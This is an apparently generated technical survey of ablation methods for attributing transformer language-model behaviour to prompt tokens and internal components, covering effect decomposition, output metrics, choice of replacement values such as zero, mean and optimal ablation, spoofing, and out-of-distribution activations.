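# Ablation methods for attributing transformer behaviour to context and internal components

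## What an ablation does inside a transformer

In an ablation, a researcher replaces part of a trained neural network's input or internal activity with a value that lacks its usual information, then measures how the output changes. In a transformer, the design behind most large language models, that part can be a word in the prompt, the stored states of earlier words, a whole layer, or a single direction in the vectors that pass between layers. If the output changes, the researcher has some evidence that the part helped cause the original output. The strength of that evidence depends on the replacement value and on how the rest of the network responded.

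*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides methods for understanding networks into those that observe and those that intervene, such as ablation. Observation alone has been unreliable for transformers. A transformer computes attention weights for how much each word draws on each earlier one, and researchers at first took these weights as explanations. But *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments showing that very different weights could give the same prediction and that deleting heavily weighted words often had little effect.

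Machine-learning papers also use "ablation" to mean training a second model without some design choice and comparing it with the first. The second model's other parts can learn to compensate for the missing part during training, so the comparison can show whether a model of that kind needs the part at all. An ablation at inference time leaves the weights as they were trained with the part present, so only this kind of experiment can help explain why a particular model gave a particular answer.

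### From tokens to logits

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position to which every later part of the network adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and at any depth it equals the embedding plus the sum of all outputs so far. In the notation of McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, layer $l$ updates the stream $z$ at position $t$ by

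$$z_t^l = z_t^{l-1} + a_t^l + m_t^l,$$

where $a_t^l$ is the output of the layer's attention and $m_t^l$ the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network of its own). Anything that adds to the stream in this way, whether a single attention head, an MLP or a whole layer, is a component.

An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. From the normalised stream, a head computes a query $q_t$ at the current position, and a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ at every position $i$ up to and including $t$. Its output is

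$$o_t = W_O \sum_{i \le t} \alpha_{ti} v_i, \qquad \alpha_{ti} = \mathrm{softmax}_{i \le t}\!\left(\frac{q_t^\top k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, $W_O$ is a learned matrix, and the attention weights $\alpha_{ti}$ are positive and sum to one. The match between query and key determines which positions contribute, and the values determine what they contribute. The MLP comes after attention and works on one position at a time.

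After the last layer $L$, the model normalises the stream and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix $W_U$:

$$\pi_t = \frac{z_t^L}{\sigma(z_t^L)}\, G\, W_U.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the root-mean-square size of the vector's entries and $G$ is a learned rescaling. The result is one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. If $\sigma$ is held fixed, each logit is a sum with one term per component.

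Attention is the only operation that carries information from one position to another, since normalisation and MLPs treat each position separately. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer with no layers can only predict the next token from the current one. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) proved more generally that a small change in a stretch of the prompt has no effect at a later position if no chain of attention leads from that stretch to that position. They checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language.

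Information can also reach a token indirectly, through intermediate tokens. For example, cutting the last token's attention to a name early in the prompt will not cut off the information if a token in between has already picked it up. In Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, Xu and colleagues found that the one-step route carried a median of 71% of the effect of removing an input, so longer routes also carry a substantial share.

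The size of an attention weight, however, does not reliably show how much a token affects the output. Xu and colleagues construct a head that gives nearly all its weight to a token but transmits nothing from it. In another head they construct, a token gets a weight of about two billionths, yet changing the token flips the output because the token's content determines its own key. Their theorem does not cover hybrid models, in which some layers are state-space layers (a different mechanism that also moves information between positions).

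### Where a researcher can intervene

An ablation replaces an activation A, for instance the attention output at layer $l$ and position $t$, with a constant ã. In the notation of causal inference, this is do(A = ã). The network no longer computes A by its normal rule, but it computes everything else by its usual rules. The logits after this intervention on prompt $x$ are $\pi_t(x \mid \mathrm{do}(A_t^l = \tilde a_t^l))$. Whether ã should be zero, an average, or a value from another prompt is a separate question.

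Changing the input is the least targeted intervention. Deleting or swapping a word changes the residual stream at that position from the first layer onward, and can also change it at every later position that attends to that one, directly or through intermediate positions.

A narrower ablation targets the stored keys and values of past tokens. These don't change as the text grows, because no position can attend to a later one, so software usually computes them once and keeps them. A researcher can overwrite them, or block attention to them, from a chosen layer onward. The current token then loses access to that part of the past at those layers, but information it received at earlier layers remains in its residual stream.

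The last option is to alter the current token's own activations, either the output of one head or MLP at the final position or the residual stream there. This leaves the keys and values from earlier tokens intact and changes only what the model computes from them.

Ablation code can miss its intended target. In each layer, GPT-2 joins the outputs of all the heads into one long vector and multiplies it by $W_O$, which mixes them, so zeroing a head-sized slice after that multiplication removes part of every head's output. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and compared it with the correct version, which zeroes the slice before the multiplication. Across the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. *Deneb-Vritra*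 (2026), a study of an encoder model, includes a simple check that its code works as intended. It copies a layer's own activations back into that layer, which must change nothing, and the measured difference was 0.0.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

When a researcher ablates a component, later components receive a different residual stream and change their outputs. The measured change therefore combines the ablated component's own contribution with the later components' responses.

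*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) distinguishes a treatment's total effect from its direct effect. Its example is a drug that gives patients headaches, for which they take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. The drug's total effect includes the effect of the aspirin. Its direct effect is what it would do if each patient took only as much aspirin as they would without treatment. Nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, but researchers can run a network on the same prompt as often as they need. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) does this to study gender bias, mainly in GPT-2. In one example, after "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%. The ratio of "he" to "she"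 rose from 0.14 to 13.1, and that change is the total effect of swapping the word.

For a component Z, let $z$ be its normal value on prompt $u$, $z'$ the replacement, Y the output measure, and M all the other components. McGrath and colleagues define:

$$TE = Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z=z')) - Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z=z))$$

$$DE = Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z=z',\, M=m(u))) - Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z=z))$$

$$IE = Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z=z,\, M=\tilde m)) - Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z=z))$$

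In the total effect (TE), everything after Z responds to the change in Z. In the direct effect (DE), everything else keeps its original value $m(u)$. In the indirect effect (IE), Z keeps its normal value while the other components take their ablation values $\tilde m$. McGrath and colleagues take these values from the alternative prompt that supplied the replacement. Pearl's stricter definition uses the values the other components take when only Z has changed. The example below follows Pearl.

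A hypothetical two-layer model has a single attention head in its first layer and a single MLP in its second. The prompt is "The Colosseum is in", and the output measure is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". The final normalisation is held fixed so that contributions to this measure add. The embedding contributes 0.5 and the head 2.0. The MLP amplifies the head's effect by adding half of whatever the head contributes, here 1.0. The ablation sets the head's output to zero.

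| Run | Embedding | Head | MLP | Rome minus Paris | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | |
| Head zeroed, MLP responds (total) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| Head zeroed, MLP frozen (direct) | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −2.0 |
| Head intact, MLP at its ablated value (indirect) | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.5 | −1.0 |

The total effect is larger than the direct effect here because the MLP depended on the head. The total effect can also be smaller. If the MLP instead raised its contribution to 2.5 when the head was ablated, the direct effect would still be −2.0, but the total effect would be only −0.5. Researchers call this pattern self-repair.

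In both versions the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. Pearl showed that this holds in linear models but can fail in nonlinear ones. It holds here, even though the MLP is nonlinear, because the two contributions are only added together. A real transformer divides that sum by $\sigma$, which depends on every contribution, so the equality is only approximate. Vig and colleagues were surprised to find that it also held approximately in their models.

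With $\sigma$ fixed, a researcher can compute the direct effect without a second run by passing the component's old and new outputs through the unembedding and subtracting. Only components at the position that makes the prediction have a direct effect. A change at an earlier position has to pass through at least one attention head to reach the output, so its effect is entirely indirect.

Researchers can also freeze a few later components at their original outputs, let the others respond, and compute the fraction of the ablation's effect that freezing removes. In the invented model above, freezing the MLP removes a third. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) zeroed one head while freezing four later heads. On the dustiest fifth of the data, the fraction was 0.030, so those four heads passed on almost none of the effect. Freezing also disturbs a network,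 so the study repeated the test with four unrelated heads, which gave −0.041. The remaining candidates for carrying the effect are the MLPs, many heads with small shares each, and the direct path to the output.

### Measuring the change in the output

The size of an effect depends on the scale. Four measures recur.

- Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Its unit is the nat.
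- Logit difference is the logit of the correct token minus that of a chosen wrong one, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.
- KL divergence compares the whole distribution before the ablation, $p$, with the one after, $q$: $\sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$, summed over the vocabulary.
- Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the correct token ranks first.

The Colosseum example shows that accuracy can miss a large effect. Ablating the head reduced the logit difference from 3.5 to 0.5. If "Rome" and "Paris" are the only possible answers, the probability of "Rome" fell from 97% to 62%, the loss rose from 0.03 to 0.47 nats, and the KL divergence is 0.36 nats. Accuracy did not change, because "Rome" still ranks first. Removing another component that contributes only 0.6 to the logit difference would then flip the answer, and by accuracy alone that minor component would look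 decisive.

Huang's measurements in GPT-2 small show two ways accuracy can miss an ablation's effect. On a word-copying task, the model was right 99.5% of the time with an average log-probability of −0.83 nats, or a probability of about 44%, so its confidence could fall considerably before the ranking changed. On an arithmetic task, accuracy was already 0.0%, so no ablation could lower it, but the log-probability of −7.44 nats could still fall.

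*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) prefers logit difference to other metrics, largely because components add to it as they add to the residual stream. Probability distorts the size of effects, since the same two-logit increase can raise it by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. However, when the model favours the wrong answer, logit difference improves under an intervention that simply damages the network, because the damage pushes the two answers toward equality. Looking at the two logits separately exposes this. KL divergence registers any change in the output, including changes irrelevant to the question. The choice of metric can also change which parts of a model appear important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that in GPT-2 XL, probability gave the last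 token of a sentence's subject more importance than logit difference did.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A part is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if the behaviour survives with little else intact. Ablating a single part tests only necessity. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two imaginary circuits. In the first, component C produces the right answer only when both A and B send it a signal. Ablating either one breaks the behaviour, so both are necessary and neither is sufficient alone. In the second, C needs only one of the two signals, so either is sufficient alone. Neither is necessary, because when one is ablated the other still sends its signal. A researcher who ablates parts one at a time will therefore find A and B in the first circuit but miss both in the second.

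A null result therefore shows that the model can do without the part while everything else is in place. The part may still have produced the behaviour in the intact run. A positive result also has limits. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, treats a large drop in performance after zeroing a set of heads as evidence that they are necessary under complete removal, but does not claim that the drop faithfully estimates what they normally contribute.

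To test sufficiency, a researcher can ablate everything outside the candidate part. A common but weaker test is to run the model on a corrupted prompt, copy in one activation from the clean run, and see whether the right answer returns. This is a form of activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize": a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into a higher logit for "Prize". Ablation shows that the head, the neuron and both words are necessary. Restoring the neuron alone brings the answer back, but the neuron could not have produced the answer by itself, because its restored value already contains the result of the head's work in the clean run.

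Some recent work evaluates candidate components using both ablation and patching. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, looked for heads that make a model's answer depend on how often each of two symbols appears in the prompt. They scored sets of heads jointly on how much of that dependence ablation removed and how closely patching restored it. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, ablating the chosen sets of 1 to 12 heads removed between 65.5% and 91.6% of that dependence.

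## Choosing the replacement value

An intervention do(A = ã) needs a value for ã, and the same head can look decisive with one value and irrelevant with another. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, put the common choices into one notation. Let $\mathcal{M}(x)$ be the model's output on prompt $x$, $A(x)$ the component's normal value there, and $\mathcal{M}_A(x,a)$ the output when $a$ replaces that value and everything later responds. Prompts come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, such as a set of sentences written for one task. The damage is the ablation loss gap,

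$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mathcal{D}}\; \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}_A(X,\tilde a),\, \mathcal{M}(X)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is usually the KL divergence. The gap measures distance from the intact model's own predictions, right or wrong, so it is never negative.

In the table, $X'$ is a second prompt drawn from $\mathcal{D}$ independently of the first, $Z$ is random noise, and $\pi(x)$ is a matched prompt that differs from $x$ only in the detail under study.

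| Ablation | Replacement for $A(x)$ | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Everything the component writes | Nothing from the component |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[A(X')]$ | Differences between prompts | The average over $\mathcal{D}$ |
| Resample | $A(X')$ | All information about $x$ | Information about another prompt |
| Gaussian noise | $A(x)+Z$ | Detail finer than the noise | A blurred copy of the original |
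| Counterfactual | $A(\pi(x))$ | The detail that differs | Whatever the two prompts share |
| Optimal | $a^*$, the constant with the smallest $\Delta$ | Differences between prompts | A constant fitted to $\mathcal{D}$ |

Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of the prompt $x$. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are total. Gaussian noise and counterfactual ablation are partial, because their replacement values depend on $x$.

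### What each value removes and leaves in place

The output of head $h$ at position $t$ is the sum of an average and a deviation, $a_{h,t}(x) = \mu_{h,t} + \delta_{h,t}(x)$. As *Thinking Sparks!* points out, zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Suppose every answer in a dataset is a person's name, and some head raises the logits of all names by the same amount on every prompt. Mean ablation would give this head an effect of exactly zero, although zero ablation could show a large effect.

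Researchers often compute the mean separately at each token position, which can leak information about the prompt into the replacement value. In one of Li and Janson's datasets, the prompts differ in length, so the mean at the last position of the longest prompt comes from that prompt alone. They therefore pooled all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. They left the padding token at the start of each sequence untouched because it is the same for every prompt and heads may attend to it when no other token gives a strong match.

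A resampled value is one the component produces on another prompt. When the two prompts have different sentence structures, almost every position receives an activation from a different word. Li and Janson found resample ablation much more damaging on a dataset with several sentence templates than on one with a single template.

Gaussian noise is the usual choice in causal tracing, a method for finding where a model stores facts. The researcher adds noise to the embeddings of the words that name the subject, as in "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", and then restores clean activations one part at a time to see which parts bring back the right answer. In GPT-2 XL, noise with three times the standard deviation of the embeddings lowered the average probability of the right answer from 30.6% to 12.3%. When Li and Janson replaced the subject with a trained constant, the probability fell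 to 8.7%. The choice also changed where the facts seemed to be stored, with the constant concentrating the recovery in fewer layers. Restoring five adjacent attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2% of the lost probability after noise, but 42.6% after the constant. Windows in the middle of the network recovered an average of 7.0% after noise and 1.7% after the constant.

Counterfactual ablation tests for the most specific information. In a standard test, indirect object identification (IOI), each prompt names two people, such as Mary and John, and ends with words like "Mary gave the apple to". GPT-2 small completes this with "John". The counterfactual prompt uses other names in the same sentence, so the replacement removes the identity of the names but keeps the grammar, the setting and the fact that a name comes next. Another test uses prompts like "The conflict began in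 1889 and ended in 18", and the counterfactual changes 1889 to 1801 so that nearly any ending fits. Counterfactual mean ablation is a variant that uses the average of $A$ over such altered prompts.

The method requires prompts that line up word for word. "Paris is a city in the country of" doesn't line up with "Paris is not a city in the country of", because "not" shifts every later word by one position. The activation for "a" in the second prompt would replace the activation for "city" in the first. Li and Janson give similar examples with misspelled words and with directions in a different order. For broad behaviours, such as grammatical correctness in ordinary text, a suitable matching prompt may not exist.

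### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into two parts. Deletion is the loss of information about the prompt that later layers would have used. Spoofing is the insertion of false or inconsistent information. The inserted value may make later layers process the prompt as if it were a different one. It may also contradict information from other components, producing a combination that never arose in training and that the network has not learned to handle.

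A hypothetical model distinguishes the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Eiffel Tower is in" through only one head, and gives the right city a probability of 97% and the wrong one 3%. If the replacement value favours neither city, the model gives each 50%, and the KL divergence from its original answer is 0.56 nats. If the replacement is the head's value on the other prompt, the model gives the wrong city 97%, and the divergence is 3.27 nats. Resample ablation draws each prompt's value half the time, so its average divergence is 1.63 nats. Resampling and the neutral replacement are both total ablations and delete the same information, so the additional 1.1 nats under resampling come from spoofing. In Li and Janson's version of the example, the model is fully certain of its answers, so the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, after deletion and infinite after inserting the other prompt's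 value.

This distinction is more precise than the common advice to keep activations "in distribution". One can almost always work out a neuron's value from the other neurons in its layer, so changing one component while holding its neighbours fixed nearly always gives a combination that no prompt would produce. Some of these combinations are harmless because later layers respond to the new value as they did to the old, while an ordinary activation from the wrong prompt can still spoof.

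### Optimal ablation

If two total ablations of the same component do different amounts of damage, the difference cannot be due to lost information, since both remove all of it. This is Li and Janson's reason for choosing the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mathcal{D}}\; \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}_A(X,a),\, \mathcal{M}(X)\big).$$

They prove that no other total ablation has a smaller loss gap. Write $g(a)$ for the expected loss when the constant $a$ replaces the component on every prompt. Any total ablation draws its replacement $\tilde a$ from some distribution that does not depend on the prompt. Fixing $\tilde a = a$ then leaves the distribution of prompts unchanged, so the expected loss given that value is $g(a)$, and the gap is the average of $g$ over the possible replacements:

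$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde a}\,[\,g(\tilde a)\,] \;\ge\; \min_a g(a) = g(a^*) = \Delta_{\text{opt}}.$$

An average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it. This argument does not apply to counterfactual ablation, where the replacement depends on the prompt, so the gap from counterfactual ablation can be smaller than the gap from optimal ablation.

No general formula gives $a^*$. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, which may not reach the minimum. The mean is already optimal if the output depends linearly on the component and the loss is squared error, but real networks can be far from linear. For example, if a component's normal values form a ring, their mean lies in the empty centre.

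Li and Janson compared the methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, ablating each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs in turn.

| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Counterfactual mean | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal gap as a share of this method's gap (median component) | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 31.7% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.833 | 1 | 0.907 |
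| Average gap | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0412 | 0.0296 | 0.0035 |

For the median component, the zero gap was about nine times the optimal gap, and the mean gap was three times the optimal gap. On Li and Janson's account, spoofing therefore made up 89% of the measured damage under zero ablation, 67% under mean ablation and 82% under resampling. The methods also ranked the components differently. Zero ablation agreed least with counterfactual ablation, which Li and Janson consider the best of the older measures because its prompts share most of their words. The median counterfactual gap was close to the optimal one, but the average was more than eight times as large, so the two methods must disagree sharply about a minority of components.

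The theorem guarantees the smallest gap, but whether that gap is the right measure of importance depends on the question. Li and Janson ask how well the model could have done without the component, and they grant that "importance" has no exact definition. If a component normally conveys precise information, any constant may pass some false information to later layers. Because the constant is optimized for performance, it could also activate a mechanism that the model does not normally use for the task.

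Fitting more constants increases the risk that the constants themselves help the model perform the task. Li and Janson also searched for small sets of connections that could perform indirect object identification (IOI) with constants replacing all the others. With 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections intact, the loss was 32% lower with optimal constants than with counterfactual values, and 88% lower than with resampled ones. They read this as evidence that small parts of the model explain more of its behaviour than earlier methods suggested. The fitted constants may have contributed to the lower loss, but Li and Janson argue that a model is unlikely to contain many dormant mechanisms able to perform a complex task, since such redundancy would waste capacity.

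### Where zero and mean ablation disagree

Most published ablations use zero or the mean. The usual objection to zero, as in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), is that there is no particular reason to consider it a neutral value for a component. Zero would be closer to neutral if the model had been trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero. But retraining with dropout would produce a different model with more redundancy.

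The choice matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1% of units that respond most to a grammatical contrast, and correlated the accuracy lost under zero ablation with that lost under mean ablation. The correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, but 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In the models with high correlations, average activations are within about a ten-thousandth of zero, so the two methods insert almost the same value, whereas GPT-2's averages often differ clearly from zero. Li and Janson measured their ninefold gap in GPT-2, so it may overstate the problem for newer models. Mean ablation can also be disruptive, since it reduced performance by 7.88% on average when applied to the selected units and by 5.82% when applied to random units.

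Zero and mean ablation can also give similar results for whole heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads most important for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Performance fell by 40.6% under zero ablation and 36.3% under mean ablation, with standard deviations of about 6 across random subsamples of the data. Zeroing five random heads reduced performance by 6.0%. Removing the chosen heads' mean output therefore accounts for little of the effect, and the damage is specific to those heads.

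A May 2026 experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, had the opposite result. A single researcher trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from many thousands. One feature responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. The researcher then ablated the heads of layer 12 one at a time on 2,000 artificial sequences, each containing a token that reappeared after a short gap.

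| Head in layer 12 | Change in the feature, zero ablation | Change in the feature, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

With zero ablation alone, head 3 (L12H3) would have appeared to be the source of the feature, but mean ablation did not reduce the feature at all for any head. At least one attribution did not depend on the method, since ablating head 6 reduced a different feature by about 30% with both.

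The researcher concluded that the zero-ablation result came from an activation that had never occurred in the model. The results are also consistent with head 3 driving the feature. The mean was taken over the same repeat sequences, so it may include what the head usually adds to the feature when a word recurs, and mean ablation would preserve that contribution. Replacement values from matched sequences without a repeat could help distinguish the two explanations, but the experiment included neither counterfactual nor resample ablation. It covered one layer of one model, used artificial text, and measured effect sizes in a single run.

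For sparse autoencoder features, zero can be a more natural choice than the mean. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) write both ablations as edits to the activation. If a feature has strength $z$, direction $d$ and reference mean $r$, zero ablation adds $-z\,d$ and mean ablation adds $(r-z)\,d$. A given feature is inactive ($z = 0$) at most positions. At those positions, zero ablation changes nothing, while mean ablation adds $r\,d$ and activates the feature.

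*Thinking Sparks!* makes the fullest case for zeroing attention heads. It measures how a reasoning model's benchmark scores change when a group of heads is completely removed, and zeroing the heads does this directly. Mean ablation needs a reference dataset, and prompts in open-ended mathematics differ so much in length, content and stage of reasoning that no dataset matches them well. In a pilot on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, mean-ablating five "reasoning" heads lowered the score on a mathematics competition from about 60 to about 50, and so did mean-ablating five heads from the base model. The paper uses zero on the grounds that this version of mean ablation was too weak at separating the groups.

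This last step is open to doubt. The two groups may matter equally, and separating them does not by itself make a method better. Zeroing could also cause general damage. In the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, though not in the 7-billion-parameter version, zeroing heads from a trivia-question circuit reduced scores on all four mathematics and science benchmarks to zero. Matched controls help because they show how much general damage comes from zeroing any set of the same number of heads. Huang compared the effect of zeroing five selected heads in GPT-2 small with the effects of zeroing 1,000 random draws of control heads, and the selected heads stood out clearly on fresh data (p = 0.001).

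Still, the dependence on a dataset is a real cost of the mean. Researchers have taken it from very different places:

- *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) averages over natural text.
- *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* averages over corrupted prompts from the task being studied.
- *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which adapts models to languages with little data, averages over text in the source language.

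A mean over task prompts retains what those prompts have in common, including the question format and answer type. A mean over natural text removes much of this shared information, so a head that detects the task would matter under that mean but could appear unimportant under the task mean. The optimal constant also depends on the dataset, because its definition contains $\mathcal{D}$. Zero ablation needs no dataset, so its results are easier to reproduce, though not necessarily easier to interpret.

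### Activations outside the normal range

Spoofing is most serious when a replacement value triggers computation that never happens on real prompts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that several common interventions shift activations away from their natural distribution. Simple geometry makes such shifts likely. If a class of activations fills a disc of radius $r$, and a researcher combines the first coordinate of one activation with the second coordinate of another, the result can lie outside the disc, up to $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from its centre.

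Grant and colleagues separate harmless from pernicious divergence. It is harmless, for most claims, if later layers ignore the direction in which the activation moved. It is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit or circuit that is silent on natural inputs but affects behaviour under the intervention. They illustrate this with a small network that has four inputs and three hidden units:

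$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$

$$u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The network assigns an input to class A if its score, $u_1+u_2+u_3$, is positive and to class B otherwise. Natural class A inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), with scores of 0.25 and 0.5. Natural class B inputs are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), both with a score of 0. The unit $u_3$ outputs 0 on all four inputs.

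Adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each class B input flips both inputs to class A, as we would expect if this difference encoded the class. But the first flips only because the addition activates $u_3$, so the network reaches the expected answer through a pathway it never uses on unmodified inputs.

The same network shows how zero ablation can mislead. The third input, $h_3$, equals 1 in all four natural cases, so it carries no information about the class, and mean-ablating it changes nothing. Setting it to zero activates $u_3$ and raises the class A scores from 0.25 and 0.5 to 1.25 and 1.5. A researcher who measured importance by the change in score would conclude that $h_3$ was the strongest influence on class A.

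A network's behaviour on natural inputs does not determine how it will respond to such values. Guo and colleagues prove this with a simple construction. To a network's output $F(h)$ they add a term $\zeta^\top(h-h_1)$, where $h_1$ is a natural activation and $\zeta$ is perpendicular to every difference between natural activations. The new network gives the same output as the original on every natural input. But if the average edit has a component along $\zeta$, the two networks respond differently to it, and one can choose $\zeta$ to make that difference any size and either sign. An ablation that leaves the natural range therefore measures a real property of the network, but that property may play no part in the network's ordinary behaviour.

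One safeguard is to measure how unusual the inserted activation is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (models that score answers), fits a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ to each component's normal activations. It flags a replacement $a$ whose Mahalanobis distance $\sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$ exceeds 2, and classes a flagged replacement as pernicious if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in score. A weakness of this rule is that replacing a component that really matters would also have a large effect. Without rescaling, a cut-off of 2 would also flag almost every normal activation of a 64-dimensional head, because the typical distance for a Gaussian in $d$ dimensions is about $\sqrt{d}$, which is 8 for such a head.

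In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether distance from natural activations can identify interventions that produce the expected answer through the wrong mechanism. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which interventions had depended on them. Among interventions that produced the expected answer, Liu and Chen scored each distance measure by how often it ranked one that used a planted pathway as more unusual than a genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. On a task about "he" and "she", distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the wrong-mechanism cases were, if anything, closer to normal. Mahalanobis distance scored higher in some models but below chance in others.

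A test further downstream worked better. Liu and Chen clamped each later neuron to the range it shows on natural prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

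The experiments also bear on the disagreement about optimal constants. Liu and Chen used gradient descent to find the direction along which swapping activations between prompts best changed the answer. On the pronoun task, with pathways that pushed single neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of the successful swaps depended mainly on the planted pathway. Optimal ablation has a different objective, but it also uses gradient descent to find a value that gives the desired output, so it may well find a dormant mechanism if one exists. Because the pathways were planted, the experiments cannot show how often such mechanisms exist in ordinary models.

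In unmodified models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on neurons outside their natural range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on subject–verb agreement, where about 30% of successes relied on out-of-range activity when they barred the search from the directions that carry most of the real signal. Their check would have missed nearly all pathways that work through abnormal combinations of normal values. It also covered only interventions that copy or shift activations between matched prompts. None set a component to zero, which is the most common ablation, so the low figure is little evidence about that method.

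## Removing words and passages from the input

The simplest ablations change only the prompt. A researcher shortens it, deletes a passage, shuffles the words or keeps only the nouns, then compares the output with the original. This requires no access to weights or activations, so it also works on many commercial models. The problem of the replacement value remains. Deleting a word moves every later word forward, masking it puts an odd token in its place, and swapping it for another word adds new information. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) reports that deleting function words (grammatical words such as "the" and "of") lowered models' accuracy on a grammar test more than masking them did, which suggests that the words' positions are useful as well as their identity.

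### The share of usable information

O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, asked what a transformer gains from text several hundred tokens back. Let $\mathcal{L}(n)$ be the average loss when a model sees the last $n$ tokens, and $\mathcal{L}(f,k)$ the loss when an ablation $f$ has altered the $k$ most distant of them. The share of usable information that the ablation removes is

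$$\mathcal{A}(f,k)=\frac{\mathcal{L}(f,k)-\mathcal{L}(n)}{\mathcal{L}(n-k)-\mathcal{L}(n)}.$$

The denominator is what the model gains from the $k$ extra tokens, and the numerator is the part of that gain that the ablation destroys. Suppose the extra tokens lower the loss from 3.20 to 3.10 nats, and keeping only their nouns gives 3.12. The ablation then removes 0.02 of the 0.10 nats gained, or 20%. "Usable" means a model of this kind can exploit the information. For example, a password's hash nearly determines the password, but no efficient predictor can recover the password from it.

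Each loss in the formula is the lowest that any model of the chosen class can reach, so O'Connor and Andreas trained a new model, with GPT-2's architecture, for each kind of ablated text. A model trained only on ordinary prose may do badly on a string of nouns either because the information it needs is gone or because it was never trained on such text. Training on strings of nouns rules out the second explanation.

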